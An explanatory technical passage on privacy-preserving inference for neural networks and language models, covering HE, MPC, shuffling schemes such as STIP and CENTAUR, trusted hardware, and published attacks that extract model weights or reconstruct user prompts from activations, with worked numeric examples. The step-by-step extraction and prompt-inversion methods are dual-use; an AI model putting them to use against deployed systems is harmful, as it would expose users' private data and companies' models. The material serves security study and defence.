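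Transformers need a less convenient multiplication, of a few dozen token vectors by a large square weight matrix. For 64 tokens and a 2048 × 2048 matrix, *Fast Batch Matrix Multiplication in Ciphertexts* (Cheon, Kang and Lee, 2025) reports a time of 7.5 seconds, 29 times faster than Park's algorithm. At that speed, the four attention matrices in each layer of a 24-layer model would take twelve minutes in total, not counting the nonlinear functions that the host must also compute.

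In ordinary HE, the host can only combine ciphertexts encrypted under the same key. The hospital has to be able to decrypt its answer, so the weights must also be encrypted under a key that the hospital holds.

In Meng and Feigenbaum's scheme for decision trees, a module in a trusted environment encrypts the model separately for each user, then sends the encrypted copy to the host and the keys to the user. In their three tests, the encrypted copies were about 4 to 12 times the size of the original model. The host still sees the shape of every tree and the order of the thresholds. More seriously, a cloud provider that signed up as a customer would receive the keys to a copy of the model stored on its own machines. The model's owner can rely on this scheme only if the host and user are separate parties that never collude.

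### Users who break the protocol

Hiding the weights from the user is the weaker of the two goals, and many schemes achieve it only if the user follows the protocol. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra et al., 2021) showed how a user who deviates from a semi-honest protocol can recover the entire model. The attack applies to protocols in which the user and the owner hold shares of the activations between layers.

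It works because the user can change its own share at any time. Suppose a hidden value is −5, which is 11 on the clock, and the hospital's share is 11 while the company's is 0. ReLU should turn this value into 0. The hospital adds 6 to its share, making it 17, which is 1 on the clock. The hidden value is now 1, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The parties receive new shares of 1, say 9 for the hospital and 8 for the company. The hospital subtracts the 6 again and holds 3. The shares now add up to 11, which is −5, so ReLU has had no effect. Real protocols use far larger numbers, so one shift can keep every value positive without wrapping around the clock.

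Without its nonlinear layers, the network is a system of linear equations. The user can run the same query twice, add 1 to one hidden value in the last layer's input the second time, and subtract the first output from the second. The difference is the column of weights that multiplies that value, so repeating this for each hidden value recovers the whole last layer.

Ordinary extraction attacks use only the model's answers and recover an approximation of its weights. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' attack recovered the weights exactly, with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best of these. According to the slides for the *Muse* conference talk, they tested it on networks 100 times deeper than earlier work had managed, with 60 times as many weights.

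Returning less information does not stop attacks of this kind. *SEEK* (2022) extracts weights from protocols that combine HE with MPC and return only a class label, such as "cat". It needs fewer than 50 queries per weight on average for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights. Extracting the whole model could take more than 500 million queries, or about 18 years at one query per second. Limiting queries per customer would therefore help defend against complete extraction, but it would give less protection to a company whose most valuable weights are in a few fine-tuned layers.

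Muse's defence makes tampering detectable. Along with its share of a linear layer's output, the hospital receives a tag that depends on numbers only the company knows. If the share is 11 and the company's secret numbers are 5 and 9, the tag is 5 × 11 + 9 = 64, which is 0 modulo 16. To pass off 12 as its share, the hospital would need the tag 5 × 12 + 9 = 69, which is 5 modulo 16, and it can't work that out without the secret numbers. A guess succeeds one time in sixteen here, and practically never with the much larger numbers of the real protocol.

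Muse computes ReLU with a garbled circuit, an encrypted form of a function that the user can run only on inputs for which they hold matching labels. A cheating user could ask for the labels of a share other than the tagged one, so Muse uses a protocol that releases the labels only if the tag is correct.

Muse's online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of the equivalent semi-honest protocol. The overhead is larger in the preparation phase, where it is 20 times for communication, according to the slides. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) estimates that Muse needs at least 15 times the computation and communication of Delphi, the semi-honest system it extends. *SIMC 2.0* builds on the design in *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to reduce the overhead of security against cheating users to that of a semi-honest protocol.

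Lehmkuhl and colleagues built Muse for image networks with ReLU. The shifting trick should also work on GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, but not on softmax or layer normalisation. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues called two-party transformer inference with malicious security an open problem. Their own system, *Mosformer*, runs the computation on three servers without the user. The hospital sends the servers shares of its record and gets shares of the answer back, so it never holds an activation that it could shift.

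This moves the risk to the servers, and *Mosformer* assumes that at most one of the three cheats. It uses FSS for comparisons, with each server acting as dealer for the other two, so a dishonest dealer could hand out bad keys. Honest keys give the other two servers shares of a row of numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1 at a secret position, and the dealer also shares that position. Before the query arrives, the two servers check that the row sums to 1 and that the position matches. If the dealer shares the position 9 but puts the 1 at position 10, they see a difference of −1 and stop. Once the query arrives, all three pairs of servers run each comparison. At least one pair contains no cheater, and a check on a tag exposes any error that the third server introduces.

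*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends malicious security for language models to larger groups. Its traffic grows in proportion to the number of parties, while that of earlier protocols grew with the square of that number, and it reports speeds up to 18.9 times those of existing frameworks. A user who joined the computation as one of the parties could not shift hidden values undetected, as long as the number of cheaters stayed within the protocol's limit.

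Few published systems protect the model against users who break the protocol. Das and colleagues classify 55 of their 62 systems as semi-honest and only 4 as secure against malicious parties, with 3 unclear. At least 42 of the 49 systems that protect both the input and the model therefore do so only against users who follow the protocol. Schemes that reveal activations to the user are weaker still. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user can extract the weights from the activations.

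### What the noise gives away

Schemes that run entirely on HE give the user no activations to shift. The hospital sends a ciphertext and gets one back. But the returned ciphertext contains more than the answer, because the host's computation changes its noise in a way that depends on the weights.

Suppose the company's model computes 3x + 2y, and the hospital sends x = 5 and y = 4. The hospital should learn only the answer, 23, which many pairs of weights would produce (−1 and 7, for example). HE schemes scale numbers up to leave room for noise, so with a scale of one million the hospital encrypts 5,000,001 and 4,000,012. It knows the noise, 1 and 12, because its own device drew it. The host computes

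3 × 5,000,001 + 2 × 4,000,012 = 23,000,027

The hospital's program is supposed to round this to 23 and discard the remainder, 27. If it keeps the remainder, the hospital has two equations, 5w₁ + 4w₂ = 23 and w₁ + 12w₂ = 27, whose only solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2.

The hospital followed the protocol, so even a semi-honest user can carry out this attack. A malicious user can make it easier by choosing the noise. With noise of 1 and 1,000, the remainder would be 2,003, and the hospital could read off both weights.

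The missing property is called circuit privacy, which means that the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result. Hosts usually achieve this by noise flooding, which adds fresh random noise far larger than anything the weights could have caused. If the host adds a random number between −400,000 and 400,000 to the result above, the answer still rounds to 23. The weights' contribution of 27 now shifts the range of possible remainders by about 0.003% of its width, so the hospital learns almost nothing about the weights from one reply. Real systems aim for a much smaller leak because a user can send many queries. This requires more room for noise, which makes ciphertexts larger and slower to process. In CKKS, the noise stays in the answer as a small error, so flooding also reduces precision.

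Protocols between the user and the owner need the same protection wherever they use HE. In the preparation step above, the company returns an encrypted 3 × 12 − 6. Subtracting 6 hides the product, but the noise in the ciphertext still contains information about the 3.

A proof of query privacy concerns only what the server sees, so it does not show that the weights are hidden from the user. That requires a second proof, in which a simulator uses only the query and the answer to fabricate everything the user receives. *Fiona* considers only a curious server, so it is a scheme for query privacy. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms* also aims to hide the model's parameters from the user.

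### Copying the model through its answers

Even if a scheme hides the weights from the host, detects tampering and uses noise flooding, the hospital still gets answers that depend on the weights. For a linear model with 1,000 weights and no rounding, the hospital can recover every weight from only 1,000 well-chosen queries, because each answer is an equation in the weights.

For deep networks the equations are much harder to solve, but the last layer of a language model is linear. If a model has one hidden number h and gives its two possible tokens the scores 3h and 6h, the second score is always twice the first. The user learns the ratio of the weights, but not whether they are 3 and 6 or 1 and 2. In larger models the scores for tens of thousands of tokens are linear functions of a few thousand hidden numbers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the whole last layer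 of two small OpenAI models, up to an unknown linear transformation, for less than $20 in ordinary queries.

The attack needs scores, and HE systems that let the client choose the token reveal them with fewer restrictions than a commercial service would. AR-HE chooses the token under encryption, which hides the scores from the user.

A user can distill a model without its scores or weights by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are accusations by competitors, and neither case involved private inference, but they show that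 both OpenAI and Anthropic regard distillation from ordinary answers as a serious threat.

Cryptography can't stop customers from using the model's answers to imitate it, because the answers are what they pay for. The company can limit the number of queries, verify who its customers are, return text instead of scores and forbid imitation in its contracts. It can also look for suspicious patterns in what customers ask, but not if it adopts query privacy. It can then monitor only details such as the number of requests, their timing and the accounts they come from.

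## Hiding the intermediate data

Activations depend on both the query and the weights, so a party that sees them can sometimes work out either one. The weights make the simpler example. Suppose one layer of the company's model has two inputs and two outputs, and the hospital can see both. During one query the layer turns (1, 0) into (2, 3), and during another it turns (1, 1) into (6, 8). Written as matrices with one row per query, this is

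X = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], Y = [[2, 3], [6, 8]], Y = XW

The first query gives the top row of W, (2, 3). The second output is the sum of the two rows, so the bottom row is (6, 8) − (2, 3) = (4, 5), and W = X⁻¹Y = [[2, 3], [4, 5]]. Recovering the weights of a layer with 768 inputs takes 768 queries that produce linearly independent inputs to that layer. The hospital can use the same queries for every layer, because each query produces an input and an output at every layer.

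The query is at risk when the host sees activations and knows the weights, as most hosts do. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, each row of activations depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the first row depends only on the first token. The host can run every token in the vocabulary through the same layers, see which one produces the observed row, then keep that token fixed and search for the second the same way. For example, with a vocabulary of a, b and c and the prompt "ab", the host tries a, b and c to find the first token, then aa, ab and ac to find the second. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which gives this example, proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, which is why the search works.

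Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, has 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. There are about 10²⁷⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens, but the search needs at most 12.8 million runs because it guesses one token at a time. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to about 100 candidates per position by first trying tokens that a language model predicts are likely. The attack accepts the closest match instead of an exact one, because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. Recovering 50 tokens took about two minutes. Over 1,000 prompts, the attack recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma's activations at all six layers tested, and at least 99.7% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's.

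Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, got similar results without trying every token in the vocabulary. They started from the activations in GPT-2's last layer and adjusted a made-up input until its activations matched. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, rising to 97.5% as they considered more candidate tokens at each position.

Intermediate-data privacy needs a separate check only in schemes that deliberately reveal some activations. If a scheme keeps activations encrypted or secret-shared throughout, a proof that the host learns nothing about the query also covers the activations.

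### Revealing activations to save time

Schemes that reveal activations do so because nonlinear layers are slow under cryptographic protection. A party allowed to see the activations can compute softmax or GELU in plaintext. According to Li and colleagues' study of the shuffling defence, this takes two rounds of messages regardless of the function's complexity, and papers on existing systems report speedups of tens of times.

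In split inference, the user runs the first layers of the model and the host runs the rest. The hospital sends activations instead of the record, and neither side needs cryptography. However, the host sees the exact activations. It can usually also get the weights of the first layers, because the company gives them to every customer, and then run the token-by-token search. Yuan and colleagues rejected split inference because attackers can reverse-engineer the activations.

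*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies a related arrangement in which several participants each run some of the layers. Its attacks reconstruct prompts from the activations passed between participants. Its most restricted attacker has a limited number of queries and no additional data to train on.

The user can also disguise the activations before sending them. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) trains a transform for this, which the user applies to the prompt's embeddings. The host runs the unmodified model Qwen3.8-27B on the result without receiving any text or token numbers. The same paper then breaks the transform with an attack that recovers every content token using inputs the attacker chooses. The attack also worked across all 42 pairs of trained transforms, so an attacker who has studied one version can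 read prompts disguised with another. The scheme is not designed to protect the answer, which the host generates and can read.

### Computing on shuffled numbers

Shuffled-activation schemes let a party see the activation values but not their original positions. They use two identities involving a permutation matrix π, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so Xπ is X with its columns reordered.

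f(Xπ) = f(X)π

Xπ(Wπ)ᵀ = XWᵀ

The first identity holds for functions such as ReLU and GELU, which act on each number separately. ReLU turns the row (5, −3, 2) into (5, 0, 2) and the shuffled row (2, 5, −3) into (2, 5, 0), which is the same result in the shuffled order. Softmax and layer normalisation also use a sum or mean over the row, which does not depend on the order, so the identity still holds as long as no number moves to another row.

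The second identity holds because multiplying by π and then by πᵀ restores the original order. With inputs (5, 2) and weights (3, 4), a layer computes 5 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 23. Reversing the order of both gives 2 × 4 + 5 × 3, which is also 23.

A host can therefore run a shuffled model on shuffled data and get a correct answer in shuffled order. Yuan and colleagues built their protocol, STIP, on this. Before any query arrives, the company draws one permutation, π, for the input, another, π_c, for the output, and three more for each layer. It then reorders the rows and columns of every weight matrix. The matrix W₁, which makes the queries in the attention step, becomes πᵀW₁π₁. It accepts an input in the order π and returns an output in the order π₁:

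Xπ · πᵀW₁π₁ = XW₁π₁

The company sends the reordered model to the cloud provider and gives the hospital π, π_c and the embedding table. It keeps the other permutations to itself. For each query, the hospital looks up the embeddings of the record's tokens, shuffles each row with π and uploads the result. The cloud provider runs the model with its usual software and returns the scores for the next token in the order π_c. The hospital restores the original order, picks a token and adds it to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text for each token of the answer.

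Yuan and colleagues shuffle the numbers within each row and leave the tokens in order. If they shuffled the tokens, a ten-token prompt would have only 3.6 million possible orders, and a computer can try them all. The host would also need the attention mask (the matrix that stops a token from drawing on later ones) shuffled the same way, which would reveal the order.

STIP leaves the attention scores unprotected. The model multiplies Q by Kᵀ, and both arrive in the order π₁, so the shuffles cancel:

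Qπ₁(Kπ₁)ᵀ = Qπ₁π₁ᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

The cloud provider therefore sees the true scores. Luo and colleagues ran a known attack on these scores and recovered 100% of the text from the first layer of BERT-Large and 96.7% from the first layer of GPT-2 Large.

CENTAUR is designed to close this leak and to avoid giving the embedding table to the hospital. The company also sends shuffled weights to the cloud provider and gives the hospital π, but the hospital splits its input into two secret shares, one for the company and one for the cloud provider. Both hold the shuffled weights, so they can run the linear layers on their shares without exchanging messages. To compute QKᵀ, they use Beaver triples that the hospital prepares.

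At each nonlinear layer, the company sends its share of the shuffled activations to the cloud provider. The cloud provider adds the two shares, applies the function to the shuffled values, splits the result into new shares and sends one of them back. The shuffles cancel in QKᵀ here as well, so the two parties first run a protocol that shuffles the shared scores again. At the end, the hospital receives both shares of the answer and undoes the last shuffle.

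| Scheme | What the company has | What the cloud provider has | What the hospital has |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIP | Original weights, all permutations | Shuffled weights, shuffled activations, true attention scores | Embedding table, input and output permutations, answer |
| CENTAUR | Original weights, all permutations, one share of each activation | Shuffled weights, one share of each activation, shuffled activations at nonlinear layers | One permutation, answer |

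Accounts of CENTAUR differ on who sees the shuffled activations. Thomas and colleagues write at one point that the developer does, and Li and colleagues list CENTAUR among schemes that show them to the user. Luo and colleagues describe the protocol as showing them to the cloud provider.

### Recovering the prompt from shuffled activations

Luo and colleagues tested CENTAUR with three attacks on activations from the first transformer layer, where they expected the most leakage. SIP trains a model to turn activations back into text. EIA searches for an input whose activations match the observed ones, and BRE does the same among embeddings instead of words. They scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the original and the reconstruction share in the same order. A score of 100 means a perfect reconstruction. As a baseline, they ran each attack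 on random numbers.

| Attack | Model | Original activations | Shuffled activations | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | BERT-Large | 84.09 | 3.86 | 3.91 |
| EIA | BERT-Large | 59.24 | 2.58 | 2.13 |
| BRE | BERT-Large | 38.45 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| SIP | GPT-2 Large | 87.64 | 5.40 | 5.18 |
| EIA | GPT-2 Large | 90.99 | 6.39 | 3.85 |
| BRE | GPT-2 Large | 75.47 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Each figure averages four activations, and the individual scores vary widely. With SIP on GPT-2 Large, one activation gave 12.90 when shuffled and 2.69 for random numbers, while another gave 6.10 and 14.65. The small gaps in the table are therefore probably noise.

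In the tests, these three attacks, which rely on activations being in their usual order, fail on shuffled ones. The tests do not cover attacks designed for shuffled activations, such as the one Thomas and colleagues built, which sorts activations before comparing them. Suppose the token "biopsy" produces the activations (0.3, −1.2, 0.8), and the host receives them as (0.8, 0.3, −1.2). Sorted from smallest to largest, both are (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). The host computes activations for every candidate token, sorts them, and picks the token whose sorted activations are closest to the sorted version of those it received.

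Sorting spares the attacker from having to find the right order, so the huge number of possible orders does not matter. Similarly, newspaper cryptograms have 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but people solve them by hand because the patterns in the language remain after the substitution.

Thomas and colleagues also attacked a stronger shuffle, which reorders the numbers within each row and then the rows themselves. Exactly one row depends on the first token alone, so the host compares each candidate for that token with all rows, removes the row that matches and continues with the second token. Across 1,000 prompts per model, the attack exactly recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts from Gemma 2's activations and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama 3.1's, depending on the layer.

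*PermLLM* (2024) applies this stronger shuffle before softmax and layer normalisation. For functions that treat every number separately, it shuffles the whole matrix at once. Thomas and colleagues have no attack on the whole-matrix shuffle, but a party that receives the softmax or layer normalisation inputs can attack those instead.

Thomas and colleagues tested the attack against the shuffles on Gemma and Llama, with the weights known, but did not attack STIP or CENTAUR themselves. To run candidates through STIP's shuffled model, the cloud provider needs the embedding table, which the company gives only to its customers. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the provider could use the output layer, which it holds in shuffled form and which in many models is the same matrix as the embedding table. Otherwise, it could collect the shuffled embeddings that users send.

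In models like Llama, a token's embedding does not depend on its position, so all STIP users who share π send the same shuffled row for the same token. The cloud provider can count how often each row occurs and use the frequencies to guess the tokens. Yuan and colleagues recommend changing the permutations regularly, but sorting the values in each row gives the same result under any permutation. If the company fine-tuned a public model, as Yuan and colleagues did for their own services, the cloud provider could probably identify most tokens by sorting each row of the public embedding table in the same way and comparing.

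BERT is a partial exception, because its activations also depend on later tokens, which breaks the token-by-token search. However, CENTAUR also lets the cloud provider see the shuffled input to the layer normalisation in the embedding step. Each row of that input depends on only one token and its position, so sorting might work there too, although Luo and colleagues did not test that activation.

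STIP and CENTAUR also rely on a statistical argument based on distance correlation, which measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other, from 0 for independence to 1. Yuan and colleagues measured an average of 0.062 between the original and shuffled weights of a GPT-2 model, compared with 0.76 for weights put through a random linear projection. They also cite a theorem that, on average, a random linear map followed by a shuffle leaves no more distance correlation with the input than reducing the input to a single random combination of its numbers.

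Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number may be enough to identify the input, because the host only has to tell 256,000 candidates apart, and one number with enough digits can distinguish that many. They also prove that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another and still be easier to reconstruct. Finally, the theorem treats each token separately, while the attack uses how each token's activations depend on the tokens before it.

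### Recovering the weights from shuffled activations

If the user receives the shuffled activations, the weights are at risk, but the prompt is not, because the user wrote it. Li and colleagues study this case with an attacker who is a semi-honest user and sees the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, with a new shuffle for every query.

The user could solve Y = XW if the numbers in every row of X were in the same order. Any shared order works, so the user only has to align the rows with one another and does not have to guess among the h! possible orders of a row with h numbers. Suppose two queries produce almost the same activations, which arrive as (0.310, −1.204, 0.846) and (−1.205, 0.845, 0.311). Matching each number to the nearest one in the other row shows that the second row's last number belongs first. With thousands of numbers, this matching is a standard assignment problem,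 which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly.

The user therefore needs queries that are nearly identical. Activations from two different prompts are too far apart to match, and exact copies of one row would only repeat the same equation. Li and colleagues get the right amount of variation from the protocol itself. MPC systems must round their scaled numbers after each multiplication, and common protocols for this make a random error in the last bit. At the default precision of 18 bits, the error is about 0.000004, so sending the same prompt thousands of times produces thousands of slightly different rows.

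Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. They report that less than 2% of the numbers were mismatched at every precision they tried, but their table shows 52 of 2,048 (about 2.5%) mismatched at 14 bits. At the default precision, the worst case was four of 768.

Rows this similar make the equations very sensitive to small errors, so the user sends 16 times as many queries as the minimum, or about 49,000 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues estimate that these would cost under a dollar at commercial prices for ordinary chatbots, with one-word answers. The real cost would be higher because private inference costs more to provide. By comparison, *SEEK* might need 500 million or more queries for a smaller model when only labels are available.

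Small errors in the recovered weights make the copied model predict text less well. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.11 and the recovered copy had 47.92. After at most six minutes of fine-tuning, the copy reached 21.15. For Pythia-70m, the corresponding figures were 31.81, 44.46 and 32.43. A customer could therefore obtain a copy that performs almost as well as the company's model without breaking any rule of the protocol.

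The attack applies directly to schemes that send shuffled activations to the user, such as PermLLM as Li and colleagues describe it. It recovers less from PermLLM, which computes the products inside the attention step privately, so the user never sees Q, K or V. Li and colleagues could still recover the combined weights W₃W₄, with larger errors for GPT-2. They left the combined weights for Q and K to future work, because recovering them requires solving for 768² (589,824) unknowns at once. They expect the attack to become less accurate on larger models, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

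Shuffling also fails to protect the weights in some HE schemes. In these, the server computes linear layers on ciphertexts, then adds noise to each result and shuffles it to hide the weights. The user decrypts the results and applies the nonlinear functions. Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Shuffling is Not Enough* that when the noise is small enough for the scheme to give correct answers, d + 1 queries to a layer with d inputs are enough to exactly recover a summary of the layer that doesn't depend on the order of its outputs.

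### Shuffled weights still work

Li and colleagues' attack does not recover the original order of the weights, but a thief does not need it. If we swap the two inputs and the two outputs of the layer at the start of this section, W becomes [[5, 4], [3, 2]], which is the same layer with its connections listed in a different order. If we also swap the next layer's rows in the same way, the network computes exactly what it did before.

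This is a problem for STIP because the company itself makes such a copy and gives it to the cloud provider. The cloud provider therefore already has, without errors, what the user in Li and colleagues' attack has to extract. It lacks only the input embeddings and the labels of the output tokens.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the cloud provider could still use the shuffled copy of the model. They gave a shuffled GPT-2 the prompt "I'm a language model," and it produced gibberish that included the words "Blazers" and "consolation". But they fed the shuffled model unshuffled embeddings, so this result only shows that the input and output layers have to match the shuffled layers between them.

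In GPT-2, the cloud provider can build a matching input end from the output layer it holds, because the embedding table is the same matrix transposed. This gives it a complete working model, though it does not know which token each row represents. It could more easily register as a customer, because every customer receives the embedding table and both missing permutations. Yuan and colleagues consider a cloud provider that poses as a customer, but as a threat to other customers who share its permutations. They propose giving customers separately permuted copies, and argue that the weights remain safe because only the company knows the permutations inside each layer. This protects the original order of the weights, but the cloud provider could run the model for its own purposes or sell answers from it without knowing that order.

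CENTAUR may protect the model even less. Its embedding step multiplies the user's shared input by weights that both the company and the cloud provider hold, and none of its three permutations covers the vocabulary. That would give the cloud provider an embedding table with every token in its usual place, though Thomas and colleagues describe the table as hidden from the cloud provider. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that CENTAUR "cannot directly achieve theoretical security" and rely on their attack experiments, but they don't try to use the shuffled weights as a model in any of those experiments.

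A company that needs model privacy against its host therefore shouldn't rely on a shuffle. In a comparison, weights should count as hidden only if the host can't run an equivalent model without the company. STIP doesn't meet that standard once the host can register as a customer.

### Attempts at repair

The simplest defense is to add noise. Thomas and colleagues tested this by adding random numbers to Gemma 2's input embeddings. For shuffled activations, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the ROUGE-L score of the text their attack recovered from 1.00 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score on a broad benchmark stayed within the normal variation, but ten times as much noise cut it to 5.8% of its original value. Rounding the weights to four bits gave little protection, as the attack still scored at least 0.71.

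The noise alone hides little of the information about the prompt. When the activations were in their original order, the attack still scored 0.93 at the lower noise level. The noise appears to work by disturbing the sorted lists, and an attack that compares them less strictly might still succeed. Thomas and colleagues warn that their result is necessary but not sufficient for security.

To prevent theft of the weights, Li and colleagues suggest keeping layer normalisation private and revealing only the inputs to softmax and GELU, the functions that take most of the running time. The user would then lack either the input or the output of every linear layer and could not set up the equations to solve for the weights. They expect this to add only a little latency but did not test it. This defence would not stop the host in STIP or CENTAUR, which has the shuffled weights from the start.

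*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) replaces the shuffle with a secret rotation, which mixes the numbers instead of only reordering them, so sorting no longer reveals anything. For example, rotating the row (3, 4) can turn it into (5, 0) or (0, 5). The client rotates the embeddings, the server runs a model whose weights have been adjusted to match, and the client undoes the rotation and picks the next token. However, a rotation preserves the length of every row (5 in this example) and the angles between rows. A server that knew the embedding table could use these to look for matches, which is a good reason for the client to keep its own fine-tuned table private, as the scheme requires. The rest of the model is public, and the scheme is not designed to protect a company's weights.

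Another approach is to show each host only some of the tokens. In *Cascade* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues divide the rows of activations among several hosts, which all know the weights. Suppose one host holds rows 3, 5 and 10 of a 12-token prompt. Row 3 depends on the first three tokens, so the host has to guess them together, which in Gemma 2 means trying up to 256,000³, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, combinations. It then has to find tokens 4 and 5 together, and then tokens 6 to 10. None of its rows depend on the last two tokens, so it can only guess them from context.

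*Hidden No More*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, presents both the attack and the defence, Cascade. Cascade also withstood attacks that train a model to reconstruct text from the rows a host sees. Because it uses no cryptography, it runs up to 100 times faster than MPC schemes.

Cascade's security depends on how hard the gaps are to fill, and real text is easier to guess than random tokens. Thomas and colleagues' proposal model cut the search from 256,000 candidates per position to about 100. If it did as well inside a gap, three missing tokens would take about a million guesses instead of 1.7 × 10¹⁶. It would probably do worse, since the host wouldn't know the preceding tokens either. Still, the number of combinations overstates the protection, just as the number of possible orders does for shuffling. Hosts that pool their rows can also close the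 gaps, so the hospital must trust them not to collude, as with secret sharing. Every host knows the weights, so Cascade can only serve companies willing to publish their model or share it with all the hosts.

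## Protection by trusted hardware

The schemes in the previous section are fast because the host computes on activations it can see, and attackers can exploit this visibility. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also computes on unencrypted activations, but in a part of the machine that the host cannot read.

### One query through a confidential GPU

Suppose the company rents a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, all in confidential mode, as Asad and Grunseid describe. The company's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software being loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes.

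Before sending the record, the hospital sends a random number and asks for a quote, a signed statement containing that number, the hash, and a public key created inside the virtual machine. The hospital checks that the signature traces back to Intel, that the hash matches the software it expects, and that the quote contains its random number, so that the cloud provider can't replay an old quote. The GPU signs a separate report that traces back to Nvidia, and it releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after the whole chain is verified.

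The hospital then encrypts the record so that only the virtual machine can read it. The cloud provider forwards the ciphertext to the virtual machine, which decrypts the record and encrypts it again before sending it to the GPU. The GPU decrypts it and runs the model as usual. If the model is spread over several B200 GPUs, they also encrypt the traffic between them. The answer returns along the same route.

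The company can protect its weights in the same way, by storing them encrypted on the provider's disks and sending the key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation. The cloud provider then never sees the weights, activations or query unencrypted, and the hospital sees only its answer.

Accuracy doesn't change, because the GPU runs the original weights with the original softmax and GELU, without polynomial approximations or retraining. Asad and Grunseid loaded identical copies of each model in their confidential and ordinary runs.

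The software inside is the weak point because it reads all the data. A program that logs every record would pass attestation if its hash were the expected one, so attestation gives the hospital little assurance unless it, or someone it trusts, has inspected the code. The host can also interfere from outside. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a rewind attack, in which the host gives the protected program an old copy of its own saved data. If the company limits each customer to 10,000 queries and the program saves its count on the provider's disk, the provider could keep resetting the count.

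### Slalom and Origami

Early protected memory areas were too small to hold a large model. Intel's SGX, the usual choice in the late 2010s, reserved 128 MB of memory for protected programs, while the image classifier VGG-16 takes up about 550 MB. GPUs had no protected mode then.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) therefore splits each layer between the enclave (SGX's name for the protected area) and an ordinary GPU in the same machine. The enclave computes the nonlinear functions, which make up about 1.5% of the computation in VGG-16, and the GPU does the matrix multiplications on blinded data.

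Suppose again that the weight is 3 and the secret input is 5, modulo 16. Before the record arrives, the enclave draws a random mask, 12, and computes 3 × 12 = 36, which is 4. When the record arrives, the enclave sends the GPU 5 + 12 = 17, which is 1. The GPU returns 3 × 1 = 3. The enclave subtracts the stored 4 and gets −1, which is 15, the correct value of 3 × 5. The GPU's owner sees only the 1, which any input could have produced. Each mask can be used only once, and the enclave must do a full multiplication to prepare it, so Slalom moves that work to the offline phase without reducing it.

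The GPU could also return a wrong result, so the enclave checks each product with Freivalds' algorithm. To verify that Y = XW, it picks a secret random vector s and tests whether Ys = X(Ws). For example, the matrices from the previous section are X = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], W = [[2, 3], [4, 5]] and Y = [[2, 3], [6, 8]]. If s = (1, 2), then Ws = (8, 14), and both X(Ws) and Ys equal (8, 22), so the product passes. If the GPU had returned 9 instead of 8 in Y, Ys would be (8, 24) and the check would fail. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute the product.

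With privacy and checking on, Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as an enclave running the whole model. It has to round inputs and weights to whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%.

But the GPU's owner learns the weights, because the GPU itself multiplies by W. Tramèr and Boneh mark Slalom in their comparison as offering no model privacy against the server. They designed it for cases where the server already has the model, so it would protect the hospital, but not the company, from the cloud provider.

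Origami (Narra, Lin and colleagues, 2019, *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*) uses Slalom's blinding for the first few layers and then runs the rest on the GPU without blinding. On VGG-19, it ran inference 15.1 times faster than running everything in the enclave, compared with 11 times for Slalom. Origami was still about eight times slower than unprotected inference on a GPU.

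To decide where blinding could stop, Narra and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct the input image from each layer's activations. In VGG-16, the reconstruction failed at layer 3, succeeded at layer 4, and failed again from layer 6 onwards. Layer 4 computes its activations from those of layer 3, so the information must have been present at layer 3 even though this attack missed it. Narra and colleagues therefore require the attack to fail on the next two layers as well, but a better attack could still succeed.

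Origami also exposes the model's output, because the last layers run unprotected. If the model classifies scans, the cloud provider can read the diagnosis. Narra and colleagues write that Origami blinds the model's parameters as well as its input, but the steps they describe blind only the data. Either way, the unprotected layers of VGG-16 hold more than 99% of its weights.

### Models on the customer's own device

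Some companies ship their model to the customer's phone or computer, where the device's owner might try to steal it. The protected area is again small and slow, so many designs keep only the most sensitive part of the model inside it.

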